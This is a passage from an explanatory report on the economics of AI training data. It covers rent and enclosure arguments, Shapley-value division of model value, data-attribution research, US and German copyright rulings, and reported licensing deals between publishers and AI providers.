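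In defending free training, Perault argues that people who can lawfully read something should be free to build on it, with or without AI, and that websites should not be able to forbid by contract what copyright law allows. Paying customers read Claude's answers lawfully, so if the principle applies to a news site's terms of service, it seems to apply to an AI provider's terms too.

The providers reply that the cases differ. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate method and says leading companies routinely use it on their own models. It objects to the false accounts, the evasion of its regional restrictions, and competitors acquiring its models' abilities at a fraction of the cost. It adds that the copies are unlikely to keep safeguards such as those against helping to develop biological weapons. Anthropic's *Can I use my outputs to train an AI model?* says customers who train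 competing models are "using our infrastructure and investment" against the company.

Opening thousands of false accounts is different from reading an open web page. But fraud cannot justify the whole rule, because the terms also apply to an honest customer who pays full price and openly trains a competitor. Not all training data is comparable to an open web page either, since Anthropic's settlement with book authors concerned copies it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries.

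For honest customers, the case for the rule depends on safety and investment. The investment argument is serious because if rivals can copy a model cheaply and push the price below $17, the original provider may not be able to fund a successor. Akerlof and colleagues gave the same reason for having copyright at all. Newspapers can make this argument too, because someone has to pay for reporting before anyone can copy it.

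A provider could answer that a distilled model does the same job as the original, whereas a model trained on a novel does not replace the novel. That distinction is fair for novels but weaker for news and reference works, where an AI answer can replace a visit to the source.

The law could treat both sides alike by letting everybody copy. On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a proposal by the technology analyst Ben Thompson for a US law that would make collecting training data fair use and bar terms that forbid distillation, at least for American companies. This would limit the providers' rents but leave writers with no claim to payment for training. Sokhansanj prefers to act against fraudulent access without creating a new property right in a model's answers. Sokhansanj also warns that the industry would become more concentrated if providers could learn from everyone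 while stopping others from learning from them.

### Is this enclosure?

When English landowners enclosed a common, villagers lost the right to graze their animals there. Williams argues that AI makes a new enclosure possible on a far larger scale, by turning the wealth of the information commons into private gain. Williams also fears for the people who look after the commons. The first enclosure destroyed a way of life as well as taking land, and editors and reviewers are now struggling with large numbers of poor AI-generated submissions.

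The word "enclosure" fits poorly because nobody has lost the text. A villager could not use a pasture once it was fenced, but anyone can still read a Wikipedia article after an AI provider has trained on it. Williams concedes that "in a limited view, the existing commons are left untouched", and that the industry adds new resources instead of seizing old ones. The trained model was never a shared resource, so keeping it private is not enclosure in the strict sense. Providers may owe something to the people whose work they used, whether or not their use counts as enclosure.

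The word is more accurate for knowledge that people are producing now. The solution to a software bug, which someone would once have posted on a public forum, may now stay on a private server. Publishers may also close pages that used to be open. Perault cites a report that The New York Times is removing its articles from digital libraries such as the Internet Archive. In that case the newspaper, rather than an AI provider, is restricting access, even if AI is the reason.

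Vincent and Pham prefer "quasi-enclosure", a term they take from the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen. They describe access to AI as a subsidised club good. Many people can use a club good at once, but its owner can exclude non-members, as a film-streaming service does. AI fits only roughly, since each answer uses some computing power. Users help one another indirectly, because one user's solution may train a model that later helps somebody else. Vincent and Pham note that providers lose money on some of what they offer. As long as access is free or cheap, it works much like a public good.

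But the provider can reduce or end the subsidy. Vincent and Pham imagine a company that drops its $200-a-month plan and sells only $100,000-a-month packages to managers who want to replace their workers. Users who had supplied the company with data for years would have no claim on the model. By contrast, anyone who had already downloaded Stack Overflow's data could keep it.

A provider that raises its price may only be ending a subsidy, not charging rent. In the subscription example, when the price is $14 a month, investors cover the other $3 of each subscriber's full cost of $17. If the price rises to $17, the subsidy ends and users are worse off, but the provider still earns no rent. Vincent and Pham accept that a higher price would not necessarily be a bad thing. Open-weight models also limit how much a provider can withdraw. People who have downloaded one can keep using it whatever its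 maker decides, although they need suitable computers and the model will gradually fall behind newer ones.

### Is the whole subscription rent?

Richard Murphy, a British accountant and tax campaigner, argues on his blog, Tax Research UK, that the subscription charge for AI is "a rent, nothing more and nothing less". He defines rent as a fee for access to an asset, charged by someone who claims the right to own it. Murphy has written more than 25,000 posts under a licence that allows free use except for commercial purposes, and no AI company has asked him for permission or paid him. He compares writers to land, which gets nothing when a tenant pays the landlord.

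This is close to the everyday meaning of rent, and it would also cover the charge for hiring a car. In the narrower economic sense, only $3 of the $20 subscription is rent. Murphy's concession that the companies make part of what they sell and should be paid for it contradicts "nothing more".

In *On the Production and Dissemination of Knowledge in the AI Era*, Hedoin draws a more careful parallel between AI companies and academic publishers. Both receive work without paying for it and charge for access to the result. But in Hedoin's account, AI companies clearly add value because their models can generate new knowledge. They also have much higher costs. The big academic publishers keep between 25 and 40 per cent of their revenue as operating profit, while Hedoin considers it an open question whether AI will be profitable at all.

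Murphy's comparison with landlords also leaves out competition. Only the owner of a plot can rent it out, but any number of companies can train on Murphy's blog. If those companies had nothing scarce, competition would push their prices down to their costs.

Murphy's complaint about payment does not depend on calling the subscription rent, since creators can go unpaid even when the provider earns no rent. The comparison with land understates the problem in one respect. Ricardo's land kept its "indestructible powers" whether or not anyone was paid, but people may stop writing new articles if they are not paid.

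Murphy wants governments to make AI companies pay for the work they use, regulate what they charge and tax their profits properly. Hedoin thinks it would be difficult to make them pay for training data directly, so he suggests taxing their profits afterwards, perhaps to fund a basic income. A tax on profits can recover part of the $3 unless competition has already removed it. In that case there is no rent to tax, and creators would need another source of payment.

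Copyright and patent owners also charge for access to knowledge, but they can do so for different reasons and for different lengths of time.

| | Copyright and patents | AI provision |
|---|---|---|
| Source of exclusivity | A legal right to forbid copying or use | Scarce computing power, staff and distribution; secret models; private user data; contract terms |
| Duration | In the US, usually the author's life plus 70 years for copyright; generally 20 years from application for a patent | No fixed term; ends when rivals catch up or the scarce assets become plentiful |
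| What the public loses | Cheap copies and the freedom to build on the work, until the right expires | None of the original text, but possibly new knowledge that goes to private servers |
| How rivals can enter | Create a different work, invent an alternative, buy a licence or wait for expiry | Train on the same public text, build on an open-weight model or, where terms allow, distil a stronger one |
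| Who bears the cost | Readers, patients and later creators | Users, if the price exceeds full cost; creators, if nobody pays them; investors, while they subsidise access |
| Available remedy | Shorter terms, narrower rights or statutory licences | More competition, limits on contract terms, taxes on rent, and separate payments to creators |

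## How much of a model's value comes from the content behind it?

AI providers can earn rent only on what their rivals lack, and much of their training text is open to everyone. But no provider would have a product without that text, so the people who wrote it can reasonably ask how much of the product's value they created. We can add up the labour that went into the text, or estimate how much worse a model would be without it. The answers range from nearly all of the value to none.

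### What it would cost to write the text again

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would have cost to pay people to write the training data from scratch for each of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. It assumes that a writer produces 30 words a minute and earns $3.85 an hour, a little more than half the US federal minimum wage. At those rates, a 100,000-word book takes 56 hours to write and costs $214, and a training set of 10 trillion words costs about $21 billion.

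These assumptions keep the estimate low, since few people can write a good book in 56 hours. Williams notes that using them underestimates the cost of creating the Encyclopaedia Britannica by a factor of 400. Even so, the estimated cost of the text is 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training the models. Kandpal and Raffel conclude that paying the people who produce training data should be the largest expense in building a model.

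Williams goes further and concludes from the result that the training materials account for most of a model's value, which makes the work done inside companies like OpenAI "incidental". That does not follow, because the cost of replacing something is only the most a buyer will pay for it, and its market value may be far lower. Ricardo's brewers would have spent a fortune bringing in water by tanker, but they paid nothing for water because it was plentiful. And a provider that expects to earn $5 billion from a model will train on less text or drop the project rather than spend $21 billion on the text.

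Much of the text would also exist without AI. People wrote forum answers to help one another, and newspapers paid for their articles by selling subscriptions and advertising. The $21 billion measures how much labour the providers have benefited from, not what the text would sell for. That labour matters to anyone who thinks the providers owe something in return.

### One source and all the sources

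Providers prefer to ask what a model would lose without a particular work. When The New York Times sued OpenAI for training on its articles, OpenAI replied in *OpenAI and journalism* (2024) that no single source, including the Times, is significant for what its models learn. But OpenAI has also said it could not train today's leading models without copyrighted material.

Meta (2025) similarly argued in a court brief that any individual book makes a negligible contribution to a model. Thirteen authors had sued it for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. According to a Meta strategy document quoted in the brief, no reasonable licensing budget could buy the tens of trillions of high-quality tokens an advanced model needs.

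Both claims can be true, just as a provider would barely notice losing one blog out of a million but would pay a lot to avoid losing all of them.

The share of a model's value credited to writers depends on how many of them are counted together. One of Meta's expert witnesses found that a single book changed a model's scores on standard tests by less than 0.06 per cent, which the witness considered no different from noise. Vincent (2025), in *One book is worth "0.06%" benchmark points to AI*, replies that this figure matters only if every author would bargain alone. If all the world's writers acted together, they could claim credit for the model's entire performance. Vincent considers both extremes unrealistic and would rather measure the contributions of whole economic sectors, firms or interest groups. He thinks no technical method can pick the right group, because that depends on which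 creators can organise.

Meta also tested books as a group, by training models with and without them. Barr and Dixit (2025), in Business Insider, report that adding science, technology and fiction books raised Llama's score on a test of yes-or-no questions by 4.5 per cent, while adding only the fiction raised it by 6 per cent. The smaller gain from the larger collection suggests that such results are noisy, or that the value of one kind of book depends on what else is in the training data. *Plaintiffs' Summary Judgment Reply and Opposition to Meta Summary Judgment* (2025), the authors' own brief, cites another internal result, from late 2022, in which the benefit of using pirated fiction was "negligible".

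The judge nevertheless concluded that books make "especially valuable training data" because they are well written and stay coherent at length, which helps a model learn to handle long documents. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Meta's head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. Meta won the ruling on training because these authors had not shown that the training harmed the market for their books.

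Meta's purchasing decisions show that even a publisher's excellent books were worth little to the company if it already had them. An engineer testified that when Meta gave up seeking book licences in 2023, it already had 90 per cent of one publisher's catalogue from the pirate library LibGen. A year later, after downloading a larger pirate collection, Meta planned to approach only the publishers with the most books it still lacked.

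### Dividing what nobody can make alone

Economists define a participant's marginal contribution as the value lost if that participant leaves and everyone else stays. Suppose an AI firm needs at least one of three interchangeable archives to build a model, and the firm and archives together create a value of 90 whether the firm uses one archive or all three. If one archive withdraws, the firm can use another, so each archive's marginal contribution is 0, but if all three withdraw, the whole 90 is lost.

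The firm's marginal contribution is also 90, because the archives cannot build a model without it. If the firm and the archives as a group each claimed what would be lost without them, they would claim 180 in total, twice what there is to share. There is therefore no single answer to what share of a model's value comes from its content. Computing power and text are both indispensable, so somebody has to choose a rule for dividing the value they produce together.

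The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed such a rule in 1953. If the participants joined one at a time, each could receive the value it added on arrival. The order is arbitrary, so Shapley averaged each participant's added value over all possible orders. This average is called the participant's Shapley value.

The firm and three archives can arrive in 24 orders. In 18 of them, at least one archive arrives before the firm, so the firm completes the first working combination and receives 90. Its average over all 24 orders is 18/24 × 90 = 67.5. In the other six, the firm arrives first and the archive that arrives second receives the 90. Each archive is second in two of these, so its average is 2/24 × 90 = 7.5. The four shares add up to 90.

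Now suppose the archives agree to bargain as one. There are then only two participants, and whichever arrives second completes the pair, so each gets 45. The archives' combined share has doubled from 22.5, even though their content is the same.

If a second, identical firm appears and would serve the same customers, the total stays at 90, but the joint archive gets even more of it. The archive receives the full 90 unless it arrives first, which happens in a third of the orders, so it averages 60. Each firm averages 15.

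| Who takes part | Archives' combined share | Each firm's share |
|---|---|---|
| One firm, three separate archives | 22.5 | 67.5 |
| Two firms, three separate archives | 36 | 27 |
| One firm, one joint archive | 45 | 45 |
| Two firms, one joint archive | 60 | 15 |

The archives contain the same work in every row, but their share depends on how easily the firms can replace them and how easily they can replace a firm. The division follows this scarcity, so it would not change if one archive had taken ten years to compile and another a weekend.

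The Shapley value is a rule for sharing fairly, but real bargaining can be harsher. A single firm facing three separate archives could play them off against each other and pay almost nothing. If two firms bid for one archive that only one of them can have, the archive might get nearly all of the 90.

The rule also gives participants a reason to manipulate the groups. Suppose one of the three separate archives splits itself into two companies, each with enough text to build the model. Each of the four archives now receives 4.5 instead of 7.5, so the owner of the two new companies collects 9 in total, a gain of 1.5, while the other two archives lose 3 each. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) calls this a shell company attack. In its experiment, dividing the data of two brands, Google and Sprite, into smaller groups distorted the royalty shares, although each brand's total data had not changed.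 It proposes rewarding each piece of data for its own contribution, however its owner groups it.

That would stop the attack, but it might also stop honest creators from gaining by acting together. In the example, if each archive kept its own value of 7.5, the joint archive would receive 22.5 instead of 45. Anyone designing a payment formula therefore has to decide whether bargaining power should count.

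### Measuring contributions in a real model

The example assumes that everyone knows what each combination is worth. For a language model, measuring a source's value directly would mean training the model again without it. If a training run costs $100 million, testing 1,000 publishers one at a time would cost $100 billion. An exact Shapley calculation would cost far more, because it requires the value of every combination of sources, and 30 sources have more than a billion combinations.

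Researchers in data attribution look for estimates that take less computation. Some methods use the calculations that adjust a model during training to estimate how a small change in one document's weight would alter an answer. Others look for training documents that resemble the answer. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as "still largely unsolved". Outsiders cannot use these methods on most commercial models because the providers do not disclose the training data. It is also unclear which parts of an answer need a source. Wührl and colleagues observe that a newsworthy claim plainly needs a reference, while "grass is green" does not.

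*DATE-LM* (Jiao, 2025) compared existing methods on three tasks: choosing useful training data, filtering out toxic or biased text, and tracing facts to their sources. No method was best at all three, and simpler techniques were sometimes competitive. The results also changed with the design of the test, which would be a problem for anyone using them to calculate royalties.

Even a single fact is hard to trace to its source. *DataDignity* (2026) tests whether a method can find the document that supplied the fact in a model's answer, including when the user disguises the question or wraps it in role-play. A standard method included the correct document in its top ten candidates 37.3 per cent of the time on average, and a method trained for the purpose raised this to 52.2 per cent. The task is difficult partly because a document on the same topic can look like the source without containing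 the fact.

Researchers can check the estimates against actual retraining, at least for small models. *dattri-LLM* (2026) did this for three models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. Keeping more detail in the calculation brought the estimates closer to the retraining results but took longer. The method worked on the largest model, OLMo, without any change to the developers' training software. Leading commercial models are much larger, and retraining one repeatedly to check the estimates would incur the expense that the estimates are meant to avoid.

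Payment requires more accurate attribution than most other uses do. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) studied models that generate music and found that two attribution methods can rank creators in nearly the same order while giving them scores that differ by orders of magnitude. For example, if one method scores three musicians 3, 2 and 1, and another scores them 100, 10 and 1, the ranking is the same, but royalties proportional to the scores would give the top musician 50 per cent under the first method and 90 per cent under the second. The paper also calculates that, with errors as large as those in current audio methods, nearly all creators and the platform would do better overall with a fixed fee.

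Even with better estimates, researchers would still have to choose what to measure. A novel may help a model write dialogue but not do arithmetic, so its score depends on which skill is tested. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) notes that both Shapley methods and influence estimates rely on such a choice, and that researchers have not agreed on a fair measure or on how to turn it into money.

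Past influence may also be a poor guide to what a provider should buy next. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that the examples that affected a model most "need not be the ones to show it next". A model may have learned a great deal from one encyclopedia but would learn little from a second with the same facts. Royalties for past influence would therefore reward different people than payments for new data.

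Attribution is much easier for retrieval use, which involves only a few documents per question. Five documents have only 32 combinations, and one can test each by running the model again with only those documents, without retraining it. This still takes a lot of computation over millions of questions, so *MaxShapley* (2025) proposes a faster way to calculate each document's share. Its scores cover only the retrieved documents, not the training text that enabled the model to read them.

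In *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans argues that negotiating licences before training may be too costly when a model uses hundreds of thousands of books, partly because it is hard to identify what each book contributes. He considers negotiation more plausible when a system relies heavily on particular documents that it retrieves.

### Does the buyer know more than the seller?

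AI providers are better placed than creators to estimate what a dataset is worth, because they can train small models with and without it and use the results to predict its effect on a larger one. *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* (He, Yang and Zhao, 2026) explores this advantage in a mathematical model. It assumes that the buyer knows the quality of the data while the owners have only a rough idea, the reverse of a used-car market, where the seller usually knows more than the buyer.

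Suppose three archives are worth $3 million, $1 million and nothing to a provider, and no owner knows which archive is which. Each owner might ask for the average, about $1.3 million. The provider can run its tests, buy the $3 million archive at that price and ignore the others. It gains about $1.7 million because it knows more than the seller. He et al. warn that such bargains could eventually discourage people from supplying good data.

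They find that the buyer keeps an advantage even if testing costs money or the owners can bargain hard. The size of that advantage in practice depends on how accurate the tests are. Meta used the pirated LibGen books to decide what was worth licensing, as the theory predicts. But its results ranged from a negligible benefit to a gain of 6 per cent, so even a large provider may have only a rough idea of what the books are worth.

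He and his colleagues also expect the value of data to depend on how good a model the provider wants. Many collections of web text will do for a modest model, so no supplier can charge much for one. A leading model may need unusually good data, and the few people who can supply it can charge more.

### Expert and synthetic data

Providers already spend heavily on some data that people write to order. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further on worked examples and questions with checkable answers. The best examples often come from specialists. Scale AI, which supplies such data, had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. Kang estimates that high-quality human data for this later stage of training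 costs more than the additional computing, and expects it to become even more expensive.

A chemist who writes a solution for Scale AI may do the same work as one who answered a similar question on a public forum ten years ago. AI providers pay only for the new solution, because it wouldn't exist otherwise and the old answer is already there to copy.

Expert data could reduce the value of older public text by giving providers a substitute. If a publisher asks too much for its chemistry textbooks, a provider can hire chemists to write exercises instead. But expert data also depends on public text, because it is used late in training, on a model that has already learned language and a lot of chemistry from other sources, which a few thousand exercises cannot fully replace.

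Synthetic data, meaning text that AI models write for training, can also raise or lower the value of the content behind a model. In *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training*, Idahl cites reported efficiency gains of six to nine times from selecting, filtering and generating data. A developer that can get that much more from the text it already has may have less reason to buy another archive. Part of the model's quality then comes from the developer's own work on the text, which Kandpal and Raffel's estimate does not include.

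But a model needs something to generate from, and an article that adds new information becomes more valuable if a provider can turn it into several useful exercises. Computing power is also growing much faster than the supply of new, high-quality web text, according to ArXivIQ's summary of the Stanford paper *Pre-training under infinite compute*. The paper found that a model could learn more from a limited dataset with the help of text generated by an earlier model trained on the same data. Such methods ease a shortage of text, but providers have a reason to develop them only because good text is becoming scarcer relative to computing power.

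The effect will probably vary by type of text. A developer can have a model write thousands of programs and keep the ones that pass a test, so another collection of routine coding exercises may soon be worth little. But generated text can't supply what a witness said in court this morning unless somebody was there to report it.

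## What have AI providers paid for content, and who received the money?

AI providers have bought licences to many archives, although nobody can yet calculate what one archive adds to a model. The provider and the rights holder can make a deal without agreeing on what the archive is worth, as long as each is better off with the deal than without it.

### What sets a price

The lowest price a seller will accept is what it loses by agreeing to the deal. Sending an AI provider another copy of an article costs a newspaper almost nothing, but the newspaper may lose readers to the provider's answers. The most a buyer will pay is the cost of going without the content, plus the damages it can expect to pay if there is no deal and the seller sues.

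Suppose a provider has already trained a model on a newspaper's archive and now wants the newspaper's new articles, which are behind a paywall. The new articles would add $20 million to the provider's profits, and sharing them would cost the newspaper $5 million in lost subscriptions. If nobody expects a lawsuit, any price between $5 million and $20 million leaves both sides better off.

Suppose the newspaper also has a 30 per cent chance of winning a $100 million judgment over the archive. A deal that settles the claim saves the provider an expected $30 million, so the most it would pay rises from $20 million to $50 million. The newspaper gives up its chance of winning that judgment, so the least it would accept rises from $5 million to $35 million. If a court then rules clearly that the training was fair use, settling the claim is no longer worth anything, and the range returns to between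 $5 million and $20 million.

The most the provider would pay also depends on the paywall. If anyone could read the new articles for free and the provider could lawfully use them, it would lose nothing by refusing to pay, so that maximum would be zero.

### The book cases

US courts weigh four factors to decide whether copying is fair use. The two that have mattered most in the AI cases are whether the copier's purpose differs enough from the original's to count as "transformative" and whether the copying harms the market for the original.

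The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was legal, but that Anthropic had wrongly acquired millions of books from pirate sites. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a settlement covering roughly 482,000 books. A US court can award at least $750 for each infringed work in most cases, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, so damages for those books could have ranged from about $360 million to $72 billion.

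Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books comes to about $3,000 per book, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). A judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. By then, authors and publishers had claimed about 91 per cent of the books. According to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the first payments, about 70 per cent of each award, should go out in the week of 23 November. Authors and publishers with rights in the same book divide the money, and a court-appointed special master settles disagreements. According to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*, the lawyers' fees come to $101 million, or about $210 per book, but two law firms left out of the award are appealing.

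The $3,000 is compensation for pirated copies, so it is a poor guide to what a licence to train on a book should cost. Alsup's ruling may have lowered that price, because he held that Anthropic had acted lawfully when it scanned printed books it had bought. A provider that can buy a second-hand copy for $10 and scan it has little reason to pay thousands for permission. HarperCollins got $5,000 a book in 2024, before the ruling. A licence may still be worth having as insurance, because other judges may disagree.

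On 25 June 2025, two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case about Meta's Llama models. The thirteen authors who sued lost because they had not shown harm to the market for their books. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains that they needed a decisive win on that point because Chhabria found the training highly transformative. But he thought that authors with better evidence could often win. His main concern was "market dilution", in which a flood of AI-written books reduces the sales of human-written ones without copying any of them. Alsup had dismissed that idea, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well creates more competing authors.

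According to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*, the authors suing Meta asked Judge Chhabria in June 2026 for permission to appeal, arguing that judges had already answered the question differently. Until a higher court decides, there is a small chance of a judgment over training on lawfully bought books. The chance is probably highest for publishers who can show falling sales in genres that AI produces easily.

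### Westlaw and The New York Times

The first US appeals court to rule on AI training sided with Thomson Reuters against the company that did the training, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court opinions. The opinions are in the public domain, but Thomson Reuters owns the copyright in the headnotes, which are short summaries that Westlaw's editors write of the points of law in each opinion.

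The startup Ross Intelligence wanted to build a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. Contractors wrote about 25,000 memos to train it. Each memo had a legal question, often adapted from a Westlaw headnote, and four to six passages that the writers graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The passages graded "great" were usually the ones Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms switched to it.

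On 29 September 2026 the appeals court upheld a ruling that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 Westlaw headnotes. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the court that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which a would-be direct competitor had copied for a very similar purpose. She added that Ross's system was not generative AI, since it only returned existing text. But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect the reasoning to come up almost immediately in pending cases about generative AI. The ruling most raises the price that owners can seek when an AI product replaces what they sell. A chatbot that answers legal questions, for example, competes more directly with Westlaw than with a novel.

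News falls in between, and the largest news case is still open. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers have brought similar claims in the same court. Both sides have asked the judge to decide the main issues without a trial. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers claim infringement of 10.8 million works and want damages for each article. At the minimum of $750 each, losing on all of them would cost $8.1 billion. The real exposure is smaller, because the judge has narrowed the claims and US law limits this kind of award to works registered in time. But even a 10 per cent chance of paying $8.1 billion is an expected cost of $810 million, more than three times what OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp over five years.

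The US government has sided with OpenAI on training, telling the judge that training on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, has asked to file a brief supporting neither side. It agrees that the training was probably fair use, but argues that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. If the judge agrees with the foundation, the ceiling on payments will fall for training and rise for retrieval.

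The judge may also have to decide whether lost licence fees count as harm to the market. If they do, every licence OpenAI signs could help the Times, because it suggests that a market exists. The law professor Matthew Sag argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that licences bought for access or to avoid a lawsuit do not prove there is a wider market, and that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible.

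Sag's distinction applies to the example above. If the provider paid the newspaper $40 million, at most $20 million bought access to the new articles, and the rest settled the claim. Nobody could tell from the total how much permission to train would sell for on its own. But a provider pays to avoid a lawsuit only because it might lose, so the payment is little evidence that the copying was fair.

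Davies and Guaglione (2026) report in *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* that publishers may also have a stronger position in licensing talks now that the court has unsealed documents in the case.

### Songs in Germany

A US ruling in favour of OpenAI would not settle what OpenAI owes in other countries. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics managed by GEMA, a German society that collects fees for songwriters and music publishers. OpenAI's appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), from the music site laut.de.

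The same court has since ruled for GEMA against Suno, a company that generates music, in a case about six songs including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". That judgment isn't final either. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court held that the model itself contained copies because users could get the songs back out of it, much as an MP3 file contains a copy although it discards some of the sound. The judges also applied US law to the training that took place in the United States, and rejected Suno's fair use defence. Suno had obtained the songs by getting round YouTube's restrictions on downloading.

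If the German rulings survive on appeal, they will help owners of famous songs more than they help most newspapers, because a model is more likely to memorise a lyric that appears on thousands of web pages than an article that appears on one. Providers can reduce their legal risk by training models to memorise less, which would lower the price they are willing to pay.

### The known deals

Most licensing contracts are confidential. The sums in the table come mainly from press reports and from companies that had to tell their shareholders.

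| Seller | Buyer | Reported sum | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | Google | $100 million | 2023 |
| Shutterstock | Several AI providers | $104 million in one year | 2023 |
| Reddit | Google and others | $203 million over two to three years | January 2024 |
| News Corp | OpenAI | $250 million over five years | May 2024 |
| News Corp | Meta | Up to $50 million a year | 2026 |
| Reach | Amazon | Not public; depends on use | 2026 |
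| Wikimedia Enterprise | Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others | Not public | By early 2026 |

Reddit's figure comes from the prospectus for its 2024 stock market listing. Shutterstock, which sells stock photographs, gave its figure to Bloomberg. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports the Meta and Amazon deals. The figures for the Times and for News Corp's contract with OpenAI come from *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (The Media Copilot, 2026), an interview with Rob Kelly, a podcast host who keeps the list of 99 deals.

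Kelly thinks the Times sued quickly because it already knew from its arrangement with Google what its content was worth. He also expects OpenAI to settle with the Times before OpenAI goes public. The Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026 by signing a commercial agreement.

OpenAI pays News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, about $50 million a year. That is a small share of News Corp's revenue, but Kelly argues that the deal could bring in more profit than most of the company's publications do, because licence income costs so little to earn.

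Like most of the academic publishers' AI income, a fee for a newspaper's archive is a windfall, but a fee for next year's articles may help pay for reporting that would not otherwise happen. The News Corp deals seem to include some of both, since they last several years and cover old and new articles.

### Paying Wikipedia for delivery

The Wikimedia deals are different because Wikipedia's text is free to reuse under its licence. Companies pay Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial arm, for fast and reliable access to it.

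Wikimedia had good reason to start charging AI providers. *Mining the commons* (Khattar and Kostakis, 2026) reports that the bandwidth used for downloading its images and videos has grown by 50 per cent since January 2024. Automated scrapers generate 65 per cent of the traffic that is most expensive to serve. Small donations from readers cover most of Wikimedia's costs, so they were in effect paying to deliver text to some of the world's richest companies. In November 2025 Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales publicly urged Google, OpenAI and others to stop scraping and pay for the service.

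Providers don't need permission to copy Wikipedia's text, and the Wikimedia Foundation itself thinks training on it was probably lawful, so fear of damages adds little to the price. The price falls between what it costs Wikimedia to supply the data and roughly what a provider would spend on collecting and cleaning the pages itself. If a provider could do that for $3 million a year, Wikimedia could not charge it $10 million, however much the encyclopedia had improved the provider's model.

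Khattar and Kostakis accept that the deals make sense as a way to recover costs, but fear that they come close to enclosure. They worry that a charity that depends on a few large customers may start to run the encyclopedia to suit those customers. They think it is fair to charge for heavy commercial use, but object to secret terms agreed without the community. They would limit the share of Wikimedia's budget that any one company can provide, and spend some of the income from the deals on smaller language editions and support for contributors.

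Anyone can still copy Wikipedia for free, so the risk that it comes to depend on AI providers' money is more serious than the risk that access to its content is restricted. The risk of dependence would grow if fewer people visited the site and donations fell as a result, because AI providers would then pay a larger share of its costs.

### From archives to answers

AI providers' content deals now focus less on training. In 2024 the vast majority of announced deals included training use. By September 2026, according to Kelly, about 40 to 50 per cent of deals emphasised training. The decline may be smaller than it looks, because a deal can include training without emphasising it.

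The floor and ceiling would lead us to expect a shift in this direction. Providers already have copies of most older public text, and the early US rulings make it less likely that they will have to pay damages for training on it. They don't have news that hasn't been published yet, and reproducing news in answers is harder to defend in court than training on it. Kelly doesn't think training deals are finished, because people keep producing new material, such as phone videos.

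Some content sellers now want customers more than a fee. Yelp, the local business review site, has a deal with OpenAI that includes a button for requesting a quote, so someone who asks ChatGPT to find a plumber can become a customer of one of Yelp's advertisers. Kelly expects the Times to make a similar deal and sell subscriptions, games and recipes inside AI answers.

Large deals also seem to be slowing down. *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026) cites a publishing executive who told a London meeting that talks with AI companies had all but stopped. A media consultant who keeps a database of newsroom AI projects considers the market for deals with model makers effectively closed. These are the views of two people, and Meta and Amazon both signed new deals in 2026. But some providers may well be waiting for the ruling in the Times case before they agree to a price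 that includes the risk of losing it.

Demand for the content itself has not slowed. People Inc., which publishes *People* and *InStyle*, says tens of thousands of bots try to copy its pages every day, and it blocks all but 38. At the Financial Times, one trial account tried to open about a million articles in eight hours, using 700,000 internet addresses.

Some AI developers now buy text from data brokers, which crawl the web to collect it. One broker, Exa, charges $1 for the full text of 1,000 pages. At that price a million articles would cost $1,000, and the publishers would get none of it. Parallel, which charges a similar price, reached a valuation of $2 billion in 2026. Jonathan Roberts, People Inc.'s head of innovation, complains that the brokers "do not create things, they resell things".

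Brokers also limit what publishers can charge everyone else. A developer who can get an article from a broker for a tenth of a cent loses very little by refusing the publisher's terms. Publishers can raise the price only if they block the brokers as well, or win a court ruling that makes buying from brokers risky.

### Large publishers, intermediaries and everyone else

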